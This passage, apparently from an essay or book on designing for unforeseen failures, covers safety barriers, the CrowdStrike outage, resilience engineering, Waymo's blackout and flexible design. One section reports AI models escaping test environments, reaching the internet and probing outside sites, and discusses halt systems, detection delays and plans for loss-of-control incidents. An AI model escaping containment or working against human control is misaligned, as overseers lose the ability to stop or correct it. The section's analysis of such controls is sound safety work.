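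Hansson's other example is Sweden's plan to bury nuclear waste in copper canisters surrounded by clay and then deep rock. Having all three barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, but a canister might fail for a reason that nobody included in the calculation. Copper, clay and rock are also unlikely to fail from the same cause, which is as important for barriers as it is for backups.

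Later barriers can still do harm. In 1915 the *Eastland*, a top-heavy passenger ship, capsized at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. A few weeks earlier, its owners had added lifeboats and rafts as part of the safety measures that followed the *Titanic* disaster. The historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight. Hansson's argument justifies lifeboats on a ship that can carry them safely, so someone has to check the ship's stability before they are added.

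### Stopping safely and waiting safely

Some barriers work by shutting the system down. Hansson's examples are the safety valve on a steam boiler, which opens when the pressure is too high, and the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. The handle would also stop the train if the driver fainted or fell out of the cab.

An automatic shutdown is useful only if it leads to a safe state, one the system can stay in without unacceptable loss. A train is usually safe when it is standing still. Air pressure holds a train's air brakes off, so if a hose bursts or a carriage breaks away, the brakes apply automatically, which stops the train.

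Other systems have no such simple safe state. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. A day later, the heat is still about half a percent of full power, or 12 megawatts for a reactor that normally produces 2,400. Without cooling, the cores melted. At NYU Langone, sensors protected the fuel pumps by switching them off, which put patients in danger.

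A neutral state, in which operators can safely do nothing, gives them time to work out what is wrong. An aircraft circling near an airport is in a neutral state until its fuel runs low. German rules require a nuclear plant's automatic systems to handle the accidents it is designed to withstand for the first 30 minutes without operator action. The core at Three Mile Island would probably have survived if the crew had waited and left the emergency cooling alone.

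### One file and 8.5 million computers

Few recent failures have spread as fast as the one the security company CrowdStrike caused in July 2024. Its program, Falcon, watches for attacks from the innermost part of Windows, where a crash takes down the whole computer. To keep up with attackers, the company sends Falcon small files that describe what to look for. It released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows devices.

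The technical fault was that the template for this kind of file had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. One of the July files required a specific value there, and Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the checks that could have prevented this.

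| Possible barrier | Why it didn't stop the fault |
|---|---|
| A check that the template and the program agree on the number of fields | CrowdStrike had none |
| Tests of the new template in March | They accepted any value in the 21st field |
| An automatic validator for each new file | It had a bug and assumed that Falcon supplied all 21 values |
| A trial of the new file on real machines | CrowdStrike relied on the March tests and on earlier files that had worked |
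| A check inside Falcon before it reads a value | CrowdStrike had none for this kind of file |
| Release to a few customers first | The file went to everyone at once |

Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not these files. A hospital that ran an older version could therefore receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else. Recovery was slow because Falcon loads when Windows starts. Many computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file, and staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows sensors back online.

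The faulty file caused a worldwide outage because the company had removed every delay between its release system and millions of machines. Perrow's critics could fairly say that ordinary care would have prevented the outage, since several of the missing checks are routine in software engineering, but the lack of care explains only why the file was faulty.

CrowdStrike has since loosened that coupling. According to SecurityWeek, an executive told a US House committee that the company now sends the files to gradually larger groups of machines, so that it can reverse a bad one before it reaches everyone. VentureBeat reports that customers can also control when they receive the files, and that Falcon now detects repeated crashes and switches to a safe mode.

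Suppose a company sends a security update to 0.1% of 8.5 million machines, then to 1%, 10% and all of them, waiting an hour between stages. A fault that crashes machines immediately would affect only 8,500 of them, but the last customers would wait three hours for protection against a new attack. Staged release helps less with faults that take time to appear. An error that occurs only on the last day of the month would go unnoticed at every stage. The first group also has to resemble the rest, or a fault may appear only when the update reaches some hospital's unusual equipment.

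### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

AI developers face a similar problem during training, when a model they haven't finished testing may act in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work and adopted a stricter rule for alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately (Fortune, 2026).

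On 20 September a configuration error let a research model reach the internet from an isolated training environment. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), monitoring software raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model first got online, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, which was about two hours late if the August rule covered this run.

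OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI described the new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), frontier models now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's models test the barriers by trying to get out. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. On the same principle as the railway air brake,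 it also stops output if Control Room itself goes down.

These are substantial improvements, but the 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem or decide what to do. In September the model had about 2 hours and 42 minutes from its first success until the run ended. If detection again took 12 minutes and the automatic pause worked, the model would have about 13 minutes. If staff had to decide instead and took their full half hour, it would have about 43 minutes.

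The most worrying detail of the September incident is that an automatic stop failed. A company can find that kind of fault beforehand only by triggering the stop regularly, including at inconvenient times. The internet restriction also covers only the research stage. Once a model passes tests of its behaviour and of the monitors, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach. On the day OpenAI published the new arrangements, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments.

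### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Some politicians want the law to require shutdown systems. Stan describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate bill would leave the switch with the companies. In September California's governor signed an order that tells officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to test it regularly. Large models are harder to shut down because they run in many data centres, built so that no single failure can stop them, and because the developer may not control all of those centres.

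*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a fuller plan for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. Responders first contain the incident by cutting off what the systems depend on, such as data centres, networks or power. They then remove the cause before restoring services, since restoring them too early would bring back the danger. Where regaining control would be impossible, no response plan can help, so Gruetzemacher recommends making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over beforehand.

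The plan separates accidents, such as automated systems competing for resources faster than people can follow, from incidents in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. Breaking the connections that sustain an accident should end it, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset easily. An AI system that is working against human control can adapt, so the response has to escalate in deliberate, authorised steps.

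| Severity | Accident | Deliberate opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic off switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the particular system |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of a national network | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination |
| Class 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

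Gruetzemacher reviews earlier proposals, including those from researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, and from Apollo Research, an AI safety group. The RAND researchers emphasise preparation and coordination between organisations, while Apollo Research has written a more specific playbook.

The weak point of Gruetzemacher's scheme is that it doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident. In the first minutes, responders may not know which column of the table applies. This matters less for class 0, because a quick, reversible halt is sensible either way and staff can investigate afterwards. It matters a great deal for class 2, because someone would have to order a long power cut, which would kill people, on evidence that might be wrong.

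Gruetzemacher's proposal to make society better able to endure a shutdown would let officials order one earlier and on weaker evidence. Suppose a halt costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage from an uncontrolled system. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in 1,000, even though nearly all halts at that level would be false alarms. If stocks of food and medicine and spare power supplies cut the cost of a halt to $1 million, stopping is worthwhile at one in 10,000.

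### Where containment stops working

A developer can halt only the copies of a model that it controls. Once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves), anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't recall those copies if it later finds a dangerous ability or a fault. CrowdStrike could at least withdraw its file and send a corrected one. A developer can try a model on small groups of users before publishing the weights, but publication happens all at once.

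Halting a model also harms the people who depend on it. Suppose the hospital that uses AI to forecast its electricity demand also lets the model decide when to start the generators. If the supplier halts the model during a storm because of an incident elsewhere, the hospital faces another disruption, perhaps one that nobody there had listed. It needs a simple substitute, such as a relay that starts the generators whenever the voltage drops, and staff who have practised working without the forecasts. OpenAI's rule that output stops when Control Room fails delays researchers somewhat. If the same rule applied to a model that thousands of hospitals used, a failure in the halt system would cut off the model for all of them at once.

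Failures can also spread through connections between automated systems. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other's program set its price slightly below the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, enough to turn $100 into $23 million in 52 rounds, close to the book's peak price. Both programs followed their rules correctly, and a maximum price in either would have stopped the rise.

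Those programs changed their prices about once a day. AI agents that buy, book and send messages can go through many more rounds before anyone checks on them. Because these agents can use almost any service that accepts text, their owners may not know which other agents theirs are dealing with. Every tool or partner an agent gains adds another connection of the kind that raised the average failure from 10 computers to 100. Owners can limit how much an agent spends, how many actions it takes in a minute and how many systems it can reach without predicting what will go wrong. But each limit makes the agent less useful, so a company that has seen no trouble for a year will be tempted to relax it.

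## People and organisations that can improvise

Engineers have to build in margins, backups and barriers before a disruption begins. If the disruption gets past all of them, people must work out a new response while it is still going on. Some organisations do this far better than others. Designers can influence this, because improvisers need spare staff, equipment and authority that somebody arranged beforehand.

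### Stretching past the limits

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, helped found resilience engineering in the early 2000s after several NASA accidents, according to the magazine Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). Woods assumes that resources are always finite and that conditions keep changing. It follows that every system has limits, and that some events will fall outside them however good the planning. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods defines graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, as a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits.

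Emergency room staff routinely adjust to a busy night without anyone rewriting the plan. But after a mass-casualty disaster they need more people, more space and quicker scans, which only the rest of the hospital can provide. Woods concludes that no unit can have enough capacity to adapt on its own, so neighbouring units have to notice when that capacity is running out and be willing to help.

A unit that has run out of capacity has reached saturation. A standard formula from queueing theory explains why this can happen suddenly. Suppose patients arrive at random and one nurse assesses them, taking a randomly varying time that averages six minutes per patient. If the nurse is busy for a share u of the time, a patient spends an average of 6 / (1 − u) minutes waiting and being assessed.

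| Share of time the nurse is busy | Average time per patient |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 100% | The queue grows without limit |

Adding 5 percentage points to the nurse's workload lengthens the average wait by just over a minute when the nurse is busy half the time, but by an hour when the nurse is busy 90% of the time. A manager who looks only at staff costs may still consider 95% efficient. Woods wants managers to monitor the unit's spare capacity relative to coming demand, as well as its current performance.

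Woods describes three ways in which adaptation breaks down, and a skill that guards against each. The hospital examples are invented.

| Breakdown | Example | Skill that guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Responding too slowly, which Woods calls decompensation | The emergency room calls in extra staff only when patients already fill the corridor | Anticipating the shortage |
| Working at cross-purposes | A ward keeps beds free for its own patients, so emergency patients have nowhere to go | Coordinating across teams and levels |
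| Keeping to outdated methods | Under pressure to keep flying, NASA discounted evidence of danger before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 | Learning before a failure occurs |

Woods's *Resilience is a Verb* recommends building these skills by giving people close to the work the authority to depart from the plan. Teams also need to trust that if they give up time to help another team, it will do the same for them, and they need experience of being surprised. NASA's Mission Control constantly practised handling faults to improve its teamwork, although it expected the next real fault to differ from all of them.

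After an accident, organisations often conclude that somebody broke a rule, so they tighten the rules and the penalties. Staff then stop using their initiative, or they hide the workarounds that keep the system running. Woods accepts that too much initiative can also lead teams to act in conflicting ways. An improvised response can be wrong, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling water.

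### Power for lower Manhattan

On 11 September 2001, the collapse of 7 World Trade Center destroyed two substations belonging to Con Edison, New York's electricity company. More than 12,000 customers in lower Manhattan lost power, and a single customer could be a whole office building. Rebuilding the substations would take many months.

Instead, its crews ran more than 30 miles of high-voltage cable along the streets from undamaged parts of the network, and covered it so that people and vehicles could cross. They brought in portable generators to supply buildings that the cables didn't yet reach. The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 17 September, and by 19 September the company had restored power to the area.

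David Mendonça and William Wallace, who studied the restoration, treat it as a mixture of planned and improvised work. Electricity crews already knew how to join cables and connect a generator, but they had to invent an arrangement of cables and generators on this scale, around a disaster site where other organisations controlled access. The improvisation also depended on ordinary reserves. A cable in the street is useful only if it connects to a substation with spare power, and a company that had cut its cable stocks and skilled crews to the minimum would have had little to improvise with. US nuclear plants now try to arrange such reserves in advance by storing portable equipment.

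This is one success at a large company in a rich city, and people chose to study it because it went well. It is good evidence that improvisation can work on this scale, but it doesn't show how much a smaller company should spend on preparation.

### What Flight 1549's crew added

Con Edison had days, but the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 had about three and a half minutes between hitting a flock of geese and landing on the Hudson. Much of what the crew needed was already on the aircraft.

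| Designed in | What people added |
|---|---|
| A small engine in the tail that can supply electricity | Captain Chesley Sullenberger started it almost at once, although the checklist put this step much later |
| Flight computers that stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift | Sullenberger chose the river and flew the landing |
| A checklist for losing both engines | First officer Jeffrey Skiles got through as much as he could, though its authors had written it for a failure at high altitude |
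| Inflatable slides that double as rafts, which this route did not require | Cabin crew turned passengers back from the rear exits, where water was coming in |

The first two rows are connected. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that Captain Sullenberger, by starting the small engine earlier than the checklist called for, had kept the electrical supply going, and with it the computers' protection against stalling. In the last seconds the aircraft was flying slower than recommended, and the computers stopped it from stalling as he raised the nose.

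The investigators also asked pilots to fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some who immediately turned back to the airport reached a runway. The aircraft crashed in the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do. An analyst who ignored this delay would have concluded that Sullenberger should have turned back. Designers make the same mistake when they assume that a human supervisor will act the moment something goes wrong.

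The crew was also lucky. It was daylight, the river was calm, and commuter ferries arrived within minutes. A similar crew on a winter night over open sea would probably have lost many passengers.

### Attempts to test the theory

Woods later set out the theory as ten general statements. They include the claims that every unit's capacity to adapt is limited and that people routinely misjudge how much of it they have. Researchers compared the statements with the failure of the V250, a high-speed train for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service on 9 December 2012, years late, and the operators withdrew every train on 17 January 2013 after ice had damaged one and others kept breaking down. Strict contracts had left the companies little freedom to help one another, and nobody had prepared a replacement service.

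The researchers broke the ten statements into 24 patterns, looked for each in 176 coded items of evidence from reports, memos and videos, and found 21. But the statements are so general that almost any failed project would match most of them. One researcher did all the coding, and the study had no successful project for comparison. The three patterns they did not fully find are more informative, because all three concern how much capacity to adapt an organisation has left. This is the central quantity in Woods's theory, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody yet has a way to measure it. It is easy to calculate for a simple queue, but it is unclear what to count in a railway involving several companies and two governments.

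Other critics call resilience a buzzword or deny that managing it adds anything to managing risk. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) cites these objections, along with a review that compared 251 definitions of resilience, but argues that the two kinds of management are complementary. Risk managers try to prevent or reduce specific, foreseeable threats, while resilience managers accept that they can't predict every risk and concentrate on what happens after a disruption begins.

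Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, contrasts an older approach to safety that studies what goes wrong with a newer one that studies why things usually go right. In a sharper criticism in 2020, Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, called his description of the older approach a caricature, because safety engineers have long designed hazards out of systems instead of merely counting failures and blaming operators. Leveson has the stronger case on the history, since the methods in earlier sections, such as safety factors and Sweden's three barriers for nuclear waste, came from conventional engineers who were worried about the unknown.

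The resilience engineers' best reply is that conventional records leave out most successful improvisation. Woods argues that people handle surprises so smoothly that their managers don't notice, and the managers then cut the slack that made this possible. An investigator who studies only accidents won't learn what prevented other accidents. This is a good reason to study ordinary work, even if one doesn't accept all ten statements.

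### San Francisco's dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The driverless taxi company Waymo told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point that afternoon or evening (Waymo, 2026). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But when the software is uncertain, a car may send a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until somebody answers.

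This usually worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the times it didn't work. The timeline combines the two filings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Signals start to fail. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours |
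| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's emergency hotline. Waymo begins recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
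| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, though in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says not all of these stops happened at dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold up a car. The city identified 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because its staff were busy with the emergency.

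By Waymo's own account, requests for human confirmation saturated its support staff. Its lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars had a bias towards asking, which had produced a backlog (*Prehearing Conference*, 2026). How badly the staff were saturated is harder to establish. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February, or one for every 43. But at a city hearing in March, the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say how long its cars had blocked traffic (SFCTA, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*).

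There may have been other causes. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in automated-driving law, speculated soon afterwards that the mobile network had failed or that Waymo had a poor system for sorting requests (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). In a statement reposted by Lightsource, a Waymo spokesperson initially mentioned local connectivity as well, but in its January filing the company mentioned only the surge in requests.

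A small surge in requests would have been enough to create a growing backlog. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. They keep up at 90 requests a minute, but at 110 the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and each new request takes three minutes to reach an agent. Stopped cars don't make new requests, which slows the growth, but they block other cars, including other robotaxis that may then need help too.

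All three of Woods's breakdowns appear in the case. Waymo responded slowly, suspending service almost an hour after requests surged and nearly three hours after the city began calling. Waiting for confirmation was the safe choice for each car, but hundreds of waiting cars obstructed the emergency services. Dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The confirmation rule was also outdated. It had worked in smaller power cuts, but Waymo had adopted it when the company had far fewer cars. The city says there had been a warning in June 2025, when it took five calls from dispatchers and a text from the mayor to get Waymo to deal with a problem.

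Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, although programming a car to wait in the road for an answer is also a design decision. Smith argues that such a car may not deserve the industry's "level 4" label, which is for vehicles that can reach a reasonably safe condition without human help. Cars that pulled over whenever an answer took more than, say, 30 seconds would still have been slow, but they would have blocked fewer streets.

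### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. An alert warns its staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Waymo told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. California has adopted rules that require driverless car companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let emergency officials electronically order the cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

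The changes at Waymo probably make another blackout less disruptive, but the next disruptions had different causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. On 18 November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company had stopped its service because cars could not get through flooded streets. An alert that counts requests about dark signals would not respond to a flood, but an alert that counted all unanswered requests would respond to any disruption that caused saturation, including one nobody has thought of, because it would measure the saturation itself.

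The state's 30-second rule has this advantage because it applies whatever caused the delay. But it covers only the first reply, so a company could answer the telephone promptly and still leave its car in front of the ambulance.

Waymo has shown some signs of learning. It suspended its Bay Area service before a storm in Thanksgiving week, after city officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). This is anticipation in Woods's sense, but it is an option only while a city can manage without the cars. In the same month, though, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into active construction zones even after corrective action (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

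### When the human in the loop can't keep up

Companies often promise that a person will supervise an AI system. Waymo's cars wait for that person, so a shortage of staff causes a traffic jam. Other systems carry on unless a person stops them, so when there are too few staff, the harm is done before anyone intervenes.

Suppose the online shop's AI agent makes 1,000 changes a day and an engineer needs three minutes to check one. Checking them all would take 50 hours. The engineer could check only the riskiest 5%, which would take two and a half hours. But somebody has to decide beforehand what a risky change looks like, so the changes that cause an unforeseen disruption may be among the 950 that nobody reads. The engineer could instead spend 20 seconds on each change, but such a quick approval would be little evidence that the change is safe.

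Even after people notice a problem, they may be slow to stop it. In OpenAI's September incident, staff acknowledged the alert quickly but took more than two hours to end the run. Automatic limits therefore have to handle the first seconds or minutes. Where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft, designers need a simple automatic mode that keeps the system running until a person understands the situation.

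Regulators are beginning to ask how many supervisors there are and what they can do. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued after the blackout that governments need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies and then asked the federal road safety agency to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A minimum number of agents per car would be easy to enforce, but it would be a poor measure of readiness for a citywide emergency, when hundreds of cars need help at once. A company could instead show how many simultaneous requests its staff can answer and what its cars do when there are more.

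Supervisors also need the skill to intervene, and they may lose it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that kept operators in practice, then leaves them the hardest cases. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% in examinations they did without it. This drop of about a fifth within months is large enough to take seriously, although the researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of it.

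Newcomers may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and the others 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code, which suggests that how people use the tool matters as well as whether they use it. The test came straight after a short task, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

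The obvious remedy is to practise without the AI. Pilots practise flying manually in simulators, and a hospital that relies on AI to start its generators can have staff start them by hand during emergency exercises. Practising is harder when it involves real patients. If the AI helps doctors find adenomas, a doctor who switches it off for one examination in five to stay in practice will sometimes miss one that the AI would have caught. The patients in those examinations bear the risk, while the benefit goes to patients who are examined when the system fails.

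## Designs that can be changed later

People who improvise during a disruption can only work with the equipment they have. Engineers can help by making that equipment easier to change, so that its owners can enlarge it, reconnect it or replace a part once they know what they are facing. This usually costs extra at the start, and the owners may never need to make a change.

### Paying for the right to change

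Engineers call this kind of advance payment a real option. *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (De Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) defines it as a "right, but not an obligation" to act later. The idea comes from finance, where an option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't require the purchase.

One example is the bridge across the Tagus at Lisbon. Its designers made it strong enough to carry a second deck for trains, and the Portuguese government paid considerably more for the steel and construction. The bridge opened in 1966, and trains began to cross it in 1999. If Lisbon had never wanted the trains, the government would have lost only the extra money it spent.

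De Neufville and colleagues calculate what such an option is worth for a multi-storey parking garage, loosely based on one at the Bluewater shopping centre in England. Each level holds 200 cars. The forecast is 750 drivers on opening day and 750 more each decade. A space in use earns $10,000 a year, and every space, used or empty, costs $2,000 a year to run. The land costs $3.6 million a year, and construction starts at $16,000 per space and rises with height. They discount future money by 12% a year, so $1 million earned in ten years counts as about $322,000 today.

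If demand follows the forecast exactly, the best garage design has six levels and is worth $6.24 million. In 2,000 simulations where demand grew unevenly and could be up to 50% above or below the forecast, the six-level garage was worth an average of $2.87 million, slightly less than a five-level garage at $2.94 million.

A third design has four levels, with columns and footings strong enough to support more levels. The extra strength adds 5% to the construction cost, or about $0.7 million. In the simulations, the owner adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

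| $ million | Six levels | Four levels with strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial construction | 22.74 | 14.48 |
| Average value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Worst loss | 24.68 | 12.62 |
| Best gain | 13.78 | 14.80 |

The worst and best figures leave out the most extreme simulations, so a larger loss is possible. Even so, the smaller garage does better in every row.

### Why the average forecast misleads

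If S is the demand and P(S) is the garage's profit at that demand, then for a garage of fixed size

average of P(S) < P(average of S)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which de Neufville and colleagues also call the "flaw of averages". For example, a garage might have 1,200 spaces and face demand that is equally likely to be 600 or 1,800. Average demand is 1,200, which would fill the garage and bring in $12 million a year. But the garage earns $6 million when demand is low and only $12 million when demand is high, because it has no room for the other 600 drivers, so its average revenue is $9 million.

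If the owner can add 600 spaces when demand is high, revenue in that case rises to $18 million and the average returns to $12 million. The owner has to pay for the extension, but only once the demand exists.

The researchers compared their flexible garage with a naive design that ignored uncertainty, but this choice makes little difference because the flexible garage is also worth $2.18 million more than the best fixed one. A stronger objection is that the model understates the cost of expanding. In the model, a fifth level costs $4.26 million whether it is built at the start or added later. Adding it later would cost more in practice, because builders would have to work above a busy garage and close part of it.

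There is less evidence from finished projects. *Flexible engineering design for infrastructure projects* (Mccarthy, 2015) reports de Neufville's estimate that flexible design can raise a project's expected value by 25–30%. It also reports that a company that planned a set of small, linked oil platforms expected a gain of almost 80%. Both figures are forecasts by people involved in the work. But owners do sometimes use their options. Australia acquired a site for a second Sydney airport on the advice of de Neufville's team, instead of building one immediately, and in 2014 the government decided to build it.

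### An option has to fit the event

The garage's designers knew the number of drivers was uncertain, so they could simulate it. Strong columns are valuable if more drivers arrive. In an event nobody foresaw, an option like this is useful only if it happens to fit. The columns might support heavier cars or a floor of flats on the roof, but they are no help if the city closes its centre to traffic or the ground beneath the garage subsides.

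Some options help in more kinds of events than others. A hospital could install an outdoor socket, above flood level, that feeds the wards directly and accepts any mobile generator. The socket would help if the normal supply failed at any point before it reached the wards, including in basement circuits like those at NYU Langone. The hospital would still have to find a generator and get it through the storm. Its engineers also couldn't calculate the socket's value as de Neufville and colleagues did for the columns, because they can't assign probabilities to events they haven't thought of.

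### Robust decision making

Even when planners can name the main uncertainties, experts may disagree about the probabilities. Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND began developing robust decision making for such cases in the early 2000s. Analysts start with a proposed plan and use a computer model to test it against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make the plan fail, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another plan to be the better choice.

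Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future. In this invented example, a coastal town chooses between a low sea wall, a high one, and a low one with foundations wide enough for the town to raise it later. Costs are in millions of dollars and include construction and flood damage.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if it rises fast | Regret, slow rise | Regret, fast rise | Largest regret |
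|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 40 | 120 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| High wall | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Low wall, wide foundations | 48 | 85 | 8 | 15 | 15 |

The wall with wide foundations is not the cheapest option in any outcome, but it always costs only a little more than the cheapest. It has the lowest expected cost if the probability of a fast rise is between about 19% and 59%, so experts whose estimates differ widely within that range can still support the same plan.

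When a town compares plans by regret, though, adding a plan it would never choose can change which of the others it prefers. A fourth plan, sandbags, might cost $5 million if the sea rises slowly and $300 million if it rises fast. Sandbags would then be the cheapest plan for a slow rise, so the high wall's largest regret would increase from $30 million to $65 million, while the low wall's would stay at $50 million. A town choosing between the two fixed walls would switch from the high one to the low one.

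Reporting that a plan fails in 300 of 1,000 simulated futures can also lead readers to think it has a 30% chance of failing, although the analyst chose those futures without knowing how likely they were. The simulations are limited to what the model includes. In the town's table, the sea gets in only by coming over the wall. If the water instead seeps up through porous rock underneath, as it does in parts of Miami, all three walls fail and the regret figures are meaningless.

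The method is most useful for finding a plan's weak points. When RAND researchers tested a southern California water agency's plans, they found that the agency would do badly mainly if the climate became drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could monitor all three conditions.

### Adaptive pathways and signposts

In the adaptive pathways method, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013, planners map possible sequences of actions instead of choosing one plan. For each action, they estimate the conditions under which it will stop being good enough and list what could follow it. They also choose signposts, which are measurements that show which future is developing, and set a trigger value for each. When a measurement reaches its trigger value, the next action should begin.

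The trigger has to allow for the time the next action takes. Suppose the town's low wall is adequate until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and raising the wall takes ten years. If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, work has to start at 50 centimetres. If the sea begins to rise by 2 centimetres a year, the trigger should move down to 40, because starting at 50 would leave only five years to do the work.

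London's flood plan is designed to be changed. The Environment Agency published it in 2012 to cover the Thames Estuary to the end of the century, with a set of indicators to monitor and decisions that depend on them. After a review in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

Pathways suit slow, measurable changes. A signpost such as the number of severe storms varies so much from year to year that a real trend may take decades to show, and by then it may be too late to act. The officials who receive the warning will also have other demands on their money, and may find reasons to raise the trigger. The main difficulty with unforeseen disruptions is that nobody can choose a signpost for a danger nobody has thought of. At best, a signpost chosen for a known danger will also detect the unforeseen one.

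### Changing the locks

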